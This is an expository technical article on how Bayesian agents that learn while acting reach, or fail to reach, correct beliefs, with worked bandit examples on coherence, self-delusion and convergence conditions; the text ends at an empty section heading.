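# Posterior self-consistency in agents that learn while acting: what it requires and how it can fail

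## Belief, action and evidence: the loop and three kinds of self-consistency

An agent that learns while acting produces its own evidence. A doctor learns about a drug by prescribing it, and a shop learns about demand only at the prices it charges. Their conclusions guide the next prescription or price, which affects what they see next. Classical statistics mostly treats a simpler case, in which the way data arise doesn't depend on what the learner thinks. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, call such data exogenous, and call data endogenous when the agent's own actions shape them. They credit the theory of the endogenous case mainly to economists. Epistemology is also relevant, and so is computer science research on bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.

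Posterior self-consistency is a property of the beliefs that an agent learning while acting reaches by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new data. The term has no settled meaning. It can mean that the agent's beliefs at different times fit together, that they agree with the outcomes of its actions, or that they eventually reach the truth. An agent's beliefs can meet the first two conditions and still stay wrong about an option it never tries.

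### How the loop runs

The agent begins with a set of hypotheses, its model. Each hypothesis θ gives a probability Qθ(y | a) to every outcome y after every action a. The prior, μ₀, spreads the agent's probability over these hypotheses. Each round t then has the same steps:

1. The policy, a rule from beliefs to actions, turns the current belief μₜ into an action aₜ.
2. An outcome yₜ comes from the true distribution for that action, Q(· | aₜ), which the agent does not know.
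3. Bayes' rule turns μₜ into the posterior μₜ₊₁, which the policy uses in the next round:

μₜ₊₁(θ) = Qθ(yₜ | aₜ) μₜ(θ) / Σθ′ Qθ′(yₜ | aₜ) μₜ(θ′)

Suppose the agent has two options. Option A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Option B also pays 1 or nothing, but its success rate is either 0.8 or 0.3, and the agent gives the higher rate a prior probability of 0.2. B's expected payoff is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. A myopic agent, which maximizes only the present payoff, takes A.

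Suppose A succeeds. A has a success probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses about B, so the posterior probability of the higher rate is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), which is still 0.2. A failure gives the same result. The agent therefore enters the second round with the same belief and takes A again, as it does in every later round. If B's rate is 0.8, the agent earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would by taking B. A forward-looking agent, which also values what it can learn from an action, might try B, since two successes in a row would raise the probability of the higher rate to 0.64 and B's expected payoff to 0.62.

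### Right models, wrong models and misfit

A model is correctly specified if one of its hypotheses gives the true outcome probabilities for every action, and misspecified if none does. The agent's model above is correctly specified if B's rate is 0.8 or 0.3. If the rate is 0.6, the model is misspecified, and no amount of data can make the posterior converge to the true rate, because the agent's prior gives 0.6 no probability.

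Hypotheses can be wrong by more or less, and the usual measure of how much is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution over a hypothesis:

KL(Q‖Qθ) = Σy Q(y) log [Q(y) / Qθ(y)]

The average uses the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate it with a fair coin and an agent that considers only the heads rates 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergences are about 0.14, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.51, so 0.6 fits best. The divergences are amounts of evidence per flip, and the gap between 0.6 and 0.3 is about 0.067, so 100 flips with 50 heads multiply the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by about e to the power 6.7, or 800. Swapping the truth and the hypothesis changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.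 If the coin's true rate were 0.9 and the hypothesis were 0.5, the divergence would be 0.37 instead of 0.51.

For an acting agent, how poorly a hypothesis fits the data depends on the action. If B's true rate is again 0.8, the false hypothesis that it is 0.3 has a divergence of 0.53 when the agent takes B and exactly zero when it takes A. The belief in the example did not move because the false hypothesis fit the data the agent collected as well as the true one did.

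### Coherence, and the law the agent believes in

The loop involves two probability laws, the agent's and the true one. Before taking B, the agent gives success a probability of 0.40, its average over the two hypotheses, while the true probability is either 0.8 or 0.3. Over whole histories, the agent's law is the mixture of its hypotheses weighted by its prior, and the true law uses Q at every step. Much confusion about Bayesian learning comes from proving a result under the agent's law and reading it as a statement about the true law.

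If the agent tries B once, a success would raise the probability of the higher rate from 0.2 to 0.4, and a failure would lower it to 1/15. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so its expected posterior is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/15 = 0.2. Coherence means that the agent's expected future posterior equals its present belief, as it does here. It holds for every Bayesian, every model and every action. The probability the agent gives to an outcome is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when the agent averages over outcomes. This leaves μₜ(θ) times the sum of Qθ(y | a) over all y, and that sum is one.

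Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* and connect the result to earlier work by van Fraassen, Goldstein and Skyrms. In probability theory, a sequence with this property is called a martingale, the model of a fair game. A coherent agent can still expect new evidence to change its belief. In one of their examples, an analyst has seen five successes in five trials and gives probability 0.84 to the hypothesis that the success rate is unknown rather than exactly one half. Another success, which the analyst thinks is 80% likely, would raise this probability to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 0.84.

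The martingale property still holds when the agent picks its own actions. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, prove this for an agent whose action in each period depends on its current belief. The expectation in their proof again uses the agent's own predictions.

The average is different under the true law. If B's rate is 0.8, the expected posterior on the truth after one trial is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1/15, or one third, well above the prior of 0.2. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, show that whenever the agent's likelihoods are right, the expected posterior on the true hypothesis is never below the prior, and equals it only when the observation carries no information about that hypothesis. This holds on average, but single observations often mislead. In their example, someone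 gives probability 0.1 to a die's being loaded so that a five comes up one time in five. If it is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that one throw will show another number and lower that probability to 0.096. The average posterior is 0.10064, only slightly above the prior. For the agent that takes A, the posterior does not change, because A's outcomes carry no information about B.

So coherence constrains how an agent revises its beliefs, but not the world. An agent certain that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten is perfectly coherent, because it expects to remain certain and it will, since Bayes' rule cannot lower a probability of one. Coherence does rule out a faulty updating rule. Suppose an agent starts with the same prior of 0.2 but, after each trial of B, moves all its probability to whichever rate gives the observed data the higher likelihood. It would be certain of the higher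 rate after one success and certain of the lower after one failure. By its own estimate, it has a 0.40 chance of ending the round certain of the higher rate, which it now believes with probability 0.2.

### On-path consistency

The next property, on-path consistency, does involve the world, and requires a belief to agree with the outcomes of the actions the agent takes, whatever it implies about other actions. Battigalli and Lanzani call the exact version a confirmed belief. At action a, such a belief must put probability one on hypotheses with Qθ(· | a) = Q(· | a), meaning those that predict the correct distribution of outcomes for a.

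An agent's beliefs must do more than give the right average prediction. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's belief is split evenly between heads rates of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct for one flip. But it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.25, and a single head raises its belief in the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.7. In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer require players' beliefs to give the correct probabilities for the whole course of play, a test the split belief about the coin would also fail.

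A separate condition is that beliefs have stopped changing. The economist Frank Hahn, as Esponda and Pouzo recount, held in 1973 that an equilibrium requires learning to be exhausted, so that new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. Battigalli and Lanzani show that a Bayesian who keeps taking one action reaches this point exactly when all hypotheses with positive probability give that action the same outcome distribution. That shared distribution can be false. The agent certain that its coin lands heads nine times in ten has exhausted its learning, even though half of its flips come up tails. But if the true hypothesis had positive prior probability, the shared distribution must be correct. Outcomes that occur have positive probability under the true hypothesis, so Bayes' rule never reduces its probability to zero in finite time, and it remains among the hypotheses that share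 the distribution.

On-path consistency also does not require the action to be sensible given the belief. Adding that requirement yields a self-confirming equilibrium, which Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no player ever observes anything that contradicts their beliefs. For cases where no hypothesis fits even the on-path data, Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, replace exact agreement with the best available fit.

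### Posterior consistency

The most demanding property is posterior consistency, which means that the posterior converges to the true hypothesis as data accumulate. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-consistent learning" and defines it in the standard way, as convergence of the posterior to a point mass on the true parameter with probability one. The paper studies agents that weigh expected information gain against expected cost, and proves a theorem about how much weight on information gain is sufficient for this convergence. The name can mislead, because in ordinary English a self-consistent belief is one that agrees with itself, which is closer to coherence, and a coherent belief can still be false.

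Posterior consistency implies on-path consistency in the limit, because a point mass on the true hypothesis gives the right probabilities for every action, including the ones the agent takes. The converse also requires each false hypothesis to be wrong about at least one action that the agent keeps taking. Under that condition, a belief that gives the right probabilities for the actions taken must converge on the true hypothesis. An agent that took B in every round would meet this condition. Sixteen successes in 20 trials, the expected number at a rate of 0.8, would move its odds from 4 to 1 against the higher rate to about 11,000 to 1 in favour.

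On-path consistency does not require a correctly specified model. If B's true rate is 0.6, both of the agent's hypotheses are false. But both are right about A, so an agent that only takes A will never see evidence of the error.

Coherence alone implies neither of the other properties, as the agent with the nine-in-ten coin shows, and they do not imply coherence. The agent that jumps to whichever rate makes the data more likely is incoherent, but it will settle on the right answer if it takes B often enough. If the true hypothesis has positive prior probability, however, coherence ensures that the agent's beliefs converge. Under the agent's own law, its beliefs are a martingale that stays between zero and one, so they converge with probability one. That law is a mixture of the hypotheses, and whatever is certain under the mixture is certain under each hypothesis with positive weight, so the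 beliefs also converge under the true law. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, establish convergence under general conditions for an agent that trades present reward against information, and they find that the limit need not be the truth.

Battigalli and Lanzani show that, with a finite set of hypotheses, such an agent's limiting belief is correct about every action it takes infinitely often. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a related result for far more general environments, in which outcomes may depend on the whole history. If the true environment has positive prior weight, then under any policy the agent follows, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value. Leike adds that the result does not extend to actions the agent does not take, so the agent may follow a policy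 much worse than another it has misjudged.

The agent that keeps taking A is in this position. Its belief is coherent in every round, and because both of its hypotheses are right about A, nothing it observes will contradict that belief. Yet if B's rate is 0.8, the agent will assign the truth a posterior probability of 0.2 for as long as it runs. The outcomes of A have the same distribution whether B's rate is 0.8 or 0.3, so no method of updating could distinguish the two cases using this agent's data. The agent would have to take B at least sometimes to distinguish them.

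## What counts as evidence when the agent chooses its own data

A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after one bad result has a skewed record of how well it works, and a statistician might want to correct for that. Whether a Bayesian agent needs such a correction depends on what guided its choices.

### Why the policy cancels

Write hₜ for the history after t rounds, meaning every action and outcome so far, and π(a | h) for the probability that the policy picks action a after history h. If hypothesis θ is true, each round contributes one factor for the choice and one for the outcome, so the whole history has probability

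P(hₜ | θ) = π(a₁) Qθ(y₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) Qθ(y₂ | a₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) Qθ(yₜ | aₜ)

The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The truth can influence its choices only through outcomes it has already seen, and those are part of the history, so θ appears in none of the policy's factors. In Bayes' rule, the same policy factors therefore appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and they cancel:

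P(θ | hₜ) = μ₀(θ) Πₖ Qθ(yₖ | aₖ) / Σθ′ μ₀(θ′) Πₖ Qθ′(yₖ | aₖ)

The actions remain in the formula only to select which outcome distribution applies in each round. A policy may also randomize, as long as its randomness is independent of θ.

Option B again has a success rate of either 0.8 or 0.3, with a prior of 0.2 on the higher rate. The agent tries B until it first fails, and sees two successes and then a failure. The likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, so the posterior on the higher rate is 0.34. An experimenter who had fixed three trials in advance and seen the same results would get the same posterior. The stopping rule affects which records are likely, but it does so equally under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the posterior.

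### Averages and intervals

Sample means are more easily biased by how the agent chooses its data. Suppose the agent tries B once, and tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.8, the sample mean is 0 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.16 and 1 with probability 0.64, which averages to 0.72. The average is below 0.8 because the agent stops after an initial failure, leaving its estimate at 0, but follows an initial success with another trial that can lower the estimate.

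A Bayesian with a uniform prior over B's success rate would have a posterior mean of 1/3 after an immediate failure, 3/4 after two successes and 1/2 after a success and a failure. Under that prior, the three records have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the posterior mean averages 1/2, the same as the prior mean. The sample mean, with the same weights, averages only 0.42. But the posterior mean is guaranteed to match the true rate only on average over the prior. If the rate is 0.8, the posterior mean averages 0.63, because the uniform prior pulls estimates from such short records towards one half.

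Intervals raise the same issue. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so its coverage is 95% on average over the prior. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible intervals approximately match the standard confidence intervals in large samples of independent data, because the influence of the prior fades and the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

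Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove a version for data that an agent chooses as it goes. Their first theorem concerns outcomes that follow a normal distribution with mean x·β and known variance σ², where x describes the chosen action and β is unknown. Any rule may pick x from the history. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the chosen x's, so that XᵀX measures how much the data reveal about β in each direction. The theorem has three assumptions:

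- The prior density is continuous, and positive at the true β.
- The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX goes to infinity, so information accumulates in every direction.
- The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue becomes negligible beside the smallest, so information does not accumulate exponentially faster in one direction than in another.

The posterior then converges to the normal distribution with mean β̂, the maximum-likelihood estimate, and variance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The convergence is in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the proof, the policy's factors cancel, which leaves a likelihood proportional to a normal density around β̂. The proof then shows that the prior is nearly constant where that density is concentrated.

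In a bandit problem, the smallest eigenvalue is the number of times the agent has taken its least-tried option. Many good bandit algorithms take an inferior option only about log n times in n rounds, which violates the third assumption. Du and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for bandits that instead assumes a bounded prior density. The number of times the agent takes each option must still grow without limit, so the theorem does not cover an agent that only takes A.

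Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee correct confidence intervals. Statisticians usually justify those intervals with a further condition, stability, under which the amount of information the agent will collect becomes predictable. Du and colleagues do not need stability for their result, but without it the standard confidence interval can have the wrong coverage, and the credible interval that converges to it then has the same error. They simulate Thompson sampling, a policy that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true, with two options and two batches of 10,000 trials. Credible intervals for the difference between the options' means had the right coverage except when the true difference was close to zero, where coverage was too high for some values and too low for others. The prior's influence can also fade very slowly, at a logarithmic rate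 for the best bandit algorithms. So the cancellation gives the agent the correct posterior, but someone who wants guaranteed coverage whatever the truth is still has to account for how the agent chose its data.

### Choices that depend on something unrecorded

The cancellation fails if the choices depend on something that affects the outcomes but is missing from the record. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are mild cases, who recover with probability 0.9, and half are severe cases, who recover with probability 0.3. A new drug makes no difference to either group. The doctor can tell the groups apart and gives the drug to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, but records only the treatment and the result. In the record, 78% of treated patients recover and 42% of untreated ones do. An analyst who applies the formula above to this record will become increasingly confident that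 the drug raises recovery by 36 percentage points.

If u stands for severity, the probability of one round is now

Σᵤ P(u) π(a | h, u) Qθ(y | a, u)

This sum does not split into a policy factor and an outcome factor, so nothing cancels. The analyst needs either the severity of each case or a model of how the doctor chooses. An unrecorded coin toss would not cause this problem, because it has no bearing on who recovers.

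An agent whose policy uses only its current belief cannot create this problem for itself, since its history determines the belief. The problem arises when someone else's choices enter its data. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that learns from recordings of an expert who knew which task was at hand, where the recordings don't include the task. More recordings don't help, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and outcomes. If the agent departs from what the expert did in one recording, it can't continue with another recording that matches its own action, because that one may come from a different task. They conclude that the agent needs explicit hypotheses about the missing variable, and in 2021 they considered how to build these into training an open problem.

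### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An expert's choices are themselves evidence for an observer who knows how the expert decides. Suppose two new hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂, each have probability 0.5, and an expert who knows which is true chooses A with probability 0.9 under θ₁ and 0.1 under θ₂. After seeing the expert choose A, the observer should raise the probability of θ₁ to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The observer has to include the policy's factor in the likelihood because the expert's choice probabilities depend on θ.

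Now suppose that an agent imitates the expert without knowing which hypothesis is true. It calculates that the expert would choose A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, samples an action with that probability, and gets A. If it updates as though the expert had chosen A, its probability for θ₁ rises to 0.9, although it has observed nothing. It then chooses A with probability 0.82 in the next round, and a second A raises its probability for θ₁ to 0.988. If the first draw had been B, its probability for θ₂ would have risen to 0.9 instead. If the agent sees no outcomes, its own draws eventually make it certain of θ₁ or θ₂, each half the time, whichever is true. Its beliefs remain coherent throughout, since its expected posterior for θ₁ before the first draw is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals its prior.

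Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions. The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, in the sense of the theory of causation developed by Judea Pearl. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside and so cut its link to whatever normally determines it. The notation is do(a), and the two updates differ by one factor:

- Conditioning: P(θ | a, y) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) Qθ(y | a)
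- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), y) ∝ P(θ) Qθ(y | a)

The agent that treats its choice of A as an intervention keeps its probability for θ₁ at 0.5 until it sees the outcome. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.7 under θ₁ and 0.3 under θ₂, and this time it fails. That agent's probability for θ₁ drops to 0.3. The agent that conditioned on its choice had already raised its probability to 0.9, and the failure lowers it only to 0.79, so it is more confident in θ₁ after the failed trial than it was before choosing A.

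Updating by intervention gives the same formula as the cancellation. The problem rarely comes up in control theory or reinforcement learning because the action there only selects an outcome distribution and has no probability of its own. It comes up when one model predicts both actions and outcomes. Intervening also requires knowing what causes what. If the agent's action determined which hypothesis was true, as when it chooses which box to hide a prize in, the agent should update on that action.

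A bandit with five options shows how the error can persist. In Ortega and colleagues' model, the expert picks the best option with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best option pays off three times in four and the others one time in four. They ran the imitating agent three times with each update, for 20 rounds per run. Of the three agents that conditioned on their actions, one took the same inferior option 19 times, another took a different inferior option 14 times, and the third found the best option early. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions took the best option in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

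Six short runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the likelihoods. Choosing an option and getting nothing has probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if that option is the best, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if a particular other option is. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence therefore doubles the odds in favour of an option when it fails. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention compares only 0.25 with 0.75, so the same failure divides those odds by three.

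Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already derived a rule that avoids the error. They assume that a designer has a suitable policy πθ for each possible environment θ, and wants a single agent that stays as close as possible to the right policy without knowing which environment it is in. They measure closeness by KL divergence, summed over time and averaged over the prior. If the calculation treats actions and outcomes alike, the best agent is a Bayesian mixture that learns from its own actions. They explain why this is wrong with the example of a statistician who has one real observation and simulates a second from her own model. She would never count the simulated value as data. If the source then uses that value to produce a third, real observation, she must take the simulated value into account when judging how likely the third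 observation was, but leave out the probability of the simulated value itself.

With actions treated as interventions, the problem has a unique solution, which they call the Bayesian control rule:

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), y₁, …, yₜ) = Σθ πθ(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ) P(θ | hₜ)

Here P(θ | hₜ) is the posterior based on outcomes alone. The agent can follow the rule by drawing one hypothesis from this posterior and using the policy made for it, which is Thompson sampling. The rule alone does not guarantee that the agent finds the right policy, and Ortega and Braun's proof that it does requires further conditions. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the approach to an agent that considers a very broad class of computable ways in which actions and outcomes might arise. There too, choosing an action does not change the weight of any hypothesis.

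Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to language models, which predict each word from the words before it, including their own. They illustrate the risk with an imagined restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction to tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect little harm where the user's words already make clear what the model needs to know. As a remedy, they propose letting the model act during training and then correcting it towards what an expert would have done at that point, which requires an expert who knows the hidden facts.

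### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents designed to update on their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to the outcomes. The agent updates after acting and again after seeing the outcome. Its prediction of its own next action is its self-model.

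A self-model can make planning easier. The agent can judge each available action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts, so it needs to plan only one step ahead. As the self-model learns from the resulting choices, the agent in effect plans further ahead. The agent can also use its self-model as evidence about similar agents, such as copies of the same AI system. Meulemans and colleagues condition on actions instead of intervening because conditioning can lead to cooperation between similar agents, and because current large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

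They also prove that the difference disappears if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The probability of the action then cancels once more, and an agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like one with no self-model. The imitator's prior lacks this independence because it pairs each hypothesis about the environment, θ₁ or θ₂, with an expert who knows it is true. Neither pairing describes an agent that is guessing, so the imitator's model of itself is wrong, and this makes its beliefs about the world wrong too.

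The imitator can still predict its own actions perfectly. Once it assigns probability 0.9 to θ₁, it predicts that it will choose A with probability 0.82. If its first draw had been B, it would have predicted A with probability 0.18. The prediction is correct in both cases because the agent draws its action from it, so its accuracy is not evidence that the agent is right about θ.

Such a prediction can also involve another agent. In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε, for some tiny ε. Each then expects to get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate and the belief comes true. If each player instead expects the other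 to defect regardless of its own choice, both defect, and that belief also comes true.

They show how agents could come to hold the cooperative belief. Two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself. If the other is not a copy, each assumes its policy was drawn independently from a prior over policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose α is 0.2, and a policy drawn from the prior has probability 0.5 of defecting in the first round, 0.3 of defecting in both of the first two, and 0.2 of defecting in all of the first three. Both agents start by defecting, and each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. The probability each assigns to the other being a copy rises to 0.33 after the first round,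 0.45 after the second and 0.56 after the third, so they cooperate from the fourth round on.

Here the belief is correct because the agents really are copies, but the same reasoning can mislead. If α were 0.6, an agent would cooperate from the start, and against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally it would never see evidence that the opponent isn't a copy. It would earn 2 per round when it could have earned 3. Defenders of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, would object to this reasoning even when the agents are copies, because when the players choose simultaneously, neither choice affects the other, and defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.

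Such agents can settle into a pattern called a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be optimal given its own model, including what the model implies about the link between its actions and those of others. As in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, the model must also give the correct probabilities for the whole course of play. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes come from a limit of models that give every action some probability, which is why the example includes ε. If every agent treats the others' current actions as independent of its own, the definition reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's. A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, replaces the agents' private beliefs about untried actions with one shared account of how their policies depend on each other.

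Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. The proof requires each agent's prior to give some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, and to rule out no history. When the agents must also learn their own payoffs, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. The same is true of the corresponding equilibrium for agents without self-models. For example, an agent may hold the self-confirming belief that any departure from its routine would be disastrous.

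## When the true hypothesis is in the model: conditions for convergence

If the model is correctly specified, whether the posterior converges to the true hypothesis depends on how the agent distributes its prior probability and on which actions it keeps taking.

### What the martingale argument proves

A theorem about martingales by the probabilist Joseph Doob implies that a coherent agent's beliefs converge, whatever its policy. The agent treats the true hypothesis as a draw from its prior. On that assumption, the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses is the agent's expectation, given the history so far, of a quantity that is 1 if the set contains the true hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. As the history grows, this expectation converges to the probability of the set given the whole infinite history.

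If the infinite history reveals whether a hypothesis is true, the agent's probability for it converges to 1 or 0, whichever is right. For example, endless tosses of a coin reveal its heads rate, which is the long-run frequency of heads. But if the agent with a prior of 0.2 on option B's higher rate only takes option A, it never sees an outcome of B, and the limit is still 0.2. Easley and Kiefer's convergence result therefore does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs converge to the truth.

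Esponda and Pouzo also point out that Doob's convergence, which has probability one under the agent's law, can fail under hypotheses with a total prior probability of zero, and the truth may be among them. There are no such exceptions if the agent considers finitely many hypotheses and gives each a positive probability. At the other extreme, someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three will be wrong if the true rate is anything else, yet the prior gives all those other rates a total probability of zero.

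### Priors that find the truth

A guarantee for the particular hypothesis that is true requires a proof under the true law. Lorraine Schwartz gave the first general theorem of this kind in 1965, for independent data that the learner does not influence. As Esponda and Pouzo state it, the theorem has two conditions:

- For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε.
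- There are statistical tests that separate the truth from all hypotheses outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero uniformly over those hypotheses.

The posterior probability of the distant hypotheses is a ratio whose numerator is the prior-weighted average of their likelihood relative to the truth. The tests ensure that this numerator shrinks roughly like e^(−cn) after n observations. The denominator is the same average over all hypotheses. Hypotheses within ε of the truth fall behind it by at most about ε in log-likelihood per observation, so they keep the denominator above roughly e^(−εn) times their prior probability. Since ε can be chosen smaller than c, the ratio goes to zero.

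If an observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, meaning every set that contains all hypotheses with outcome probabilities close enough to the true ones. David Freedman proved this in 1963 and also showed that the same condition is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes.

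For example, suppose the outcomes are whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the true probability of exceeding k is 1/√(k + 1), so very large numbers are fairly common. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a false hypothesis S, under which the probability of exceeding k is 1/(k + 1). It spreads the other half over hypotheses R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, giving 1/4 to R₁, 1/8 to R₂, and halving each time. Rₖ agrees with the truth except that it rules out numbers above k. As k grows, Rₖ gets arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But each Rₖ has infinite KL divergence from the truth, because it gives probability zero to outcomes that do occur.

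After 100 observations, the largest number seen is typically about 21,000, which refutes every Rₖ with a smaller k. The remaining Rₖ have a total prior probability of about 2 to the power −21,000. S has a divergence of only about 0.3 from the truth, so 100 observations reduce its likelihood relative to the truth by a factor of about e³⁰, far too little to offset the difference in prior probability. The agent therefore becomes certain of S, and its certainty grows with more data.

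In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) recounts Freedman's general result that, for any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but still leads the agent to the false one. Persi Diaconis and Freedman warned in 1986 that even natural-looking priors can fail. In their best-known example, a statistician measures a quantity with errors whose distribution is also unknown. Under a standard kind of prior over error distributions, the posterior for the quantity can concentrate near wrong values however many measurements the statistician takes.

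Statisticians therefore follow a rule of thumb, which Belot also reports, that spreading the prior over the whole model is usually enough for convergence when finitely many numbers describe each hypothesis, but not when a hypothesis is an entire unknown curve or distribution. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) compares the extra restrictions on the prior in these larger models to the limits that other statistical methods put on a model's flexibility. The bandit examples here have finitely many hypotheses, so the prior only has to give the true one a positive probability.

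### The condition that acting adds

Some decision makers learn from data that their decisions do not affect. In *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026) study examples such as a retailer that sees customer demand directly, however much stock it orders. Demand depends on circumstances such as the season, which change according to a known random process. Milz et al. prove that the posterior converges to the truth if the model is correctly specified and no other hypothesis fits equally well in the long run. This result does not depend on how the retailer decides what to order.

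An agent whose actions select its data needs a further condition. Write θ* for the true hypothesis and θ for a rival. In the ratio of their posterior probabilities the denominators of Bayes' rule cancel, which leaves

log [μₜ₊₁(θ) / μₜ₊₁(θ*)] = log [μₜ(θ) / μₜ(θ*)] + log [Qθ(yₜ | aₜ) / Qθ*(yₜ | aₜ)]

Given the history and the action, the last term has an average of −dθ(aₜ) under the true law, where

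dθ(a) = KL(Qθ*(· | a) ‖ Qθ(· | a))

So the rival's log-odds against the truth fall on average by the KL divergence at the chosen action. After t rounds they equal their starting value, minus the accumulated information Dθ(t) = dθ(a₁) + … + dθ(aₜ), plus noise that averages zero. The rival's posterior probability goes to zero exactly when Dθ(t) grows without bound, under these assumptions:

- The model has finitely many hypotheses, and the true one has positive prior probability.
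- The agent's choices depend on the truth only through the history.
- The log-likelihood ratios are bounded, so no hypothesis rules out, or nearly rules out, an outcome that another considers possible.

The third assumption implies that the variance of the noise in a round is at most a constant times dθ(aₜ), so an action that barely separates two hypotheses also adds little noise. If the information grows without bound, the noise grows more slowly and the rival's odds go to zero. If the information stays finite, so does the total variance, so the log-odds converge to a finite value and the rival always keeps some probability. Without the assumption, a rival could have an infinite divergence at an action the agent takes only once and still keep some probability, because the outcome the rival rules out happened not to occur.

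The condition must hold for every rival hypothesis. It doesn't require the agent to take every action, because hypotheses can link actions. A shop that knows its demand is a straight line in price can learn the demand at all prices by repeatedly charging two different prices.

In the bandit example, suppose B's true rate is 0.8 and the agent tries B in round t with probability 1/t, otherwise taking A. Each trial of B yields 0.53 units of information against the rival rate of 0.3, and each trial of A yields none. The expected number of trials of B grows without bound, like the logarithm of t, so the agent will learn the truth, but slowly. In 10,000 rounds it tries B about 10 times, which typically moves its odds from 4 to 1 against the truth to about 47 to 1 in favour. It needs about 270 million rounds to try B 20 times.

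If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected number of trials over an infinite run is only 1.64. The agent tries B in the first round and has a one in two chance of never trying it again. Since the first trial fails one time in five, there is a one in ten chance that the agent tries B once, sees a failure, and assigns the true rate a probability of 1/15 from then on.

### How much measurement an option needs

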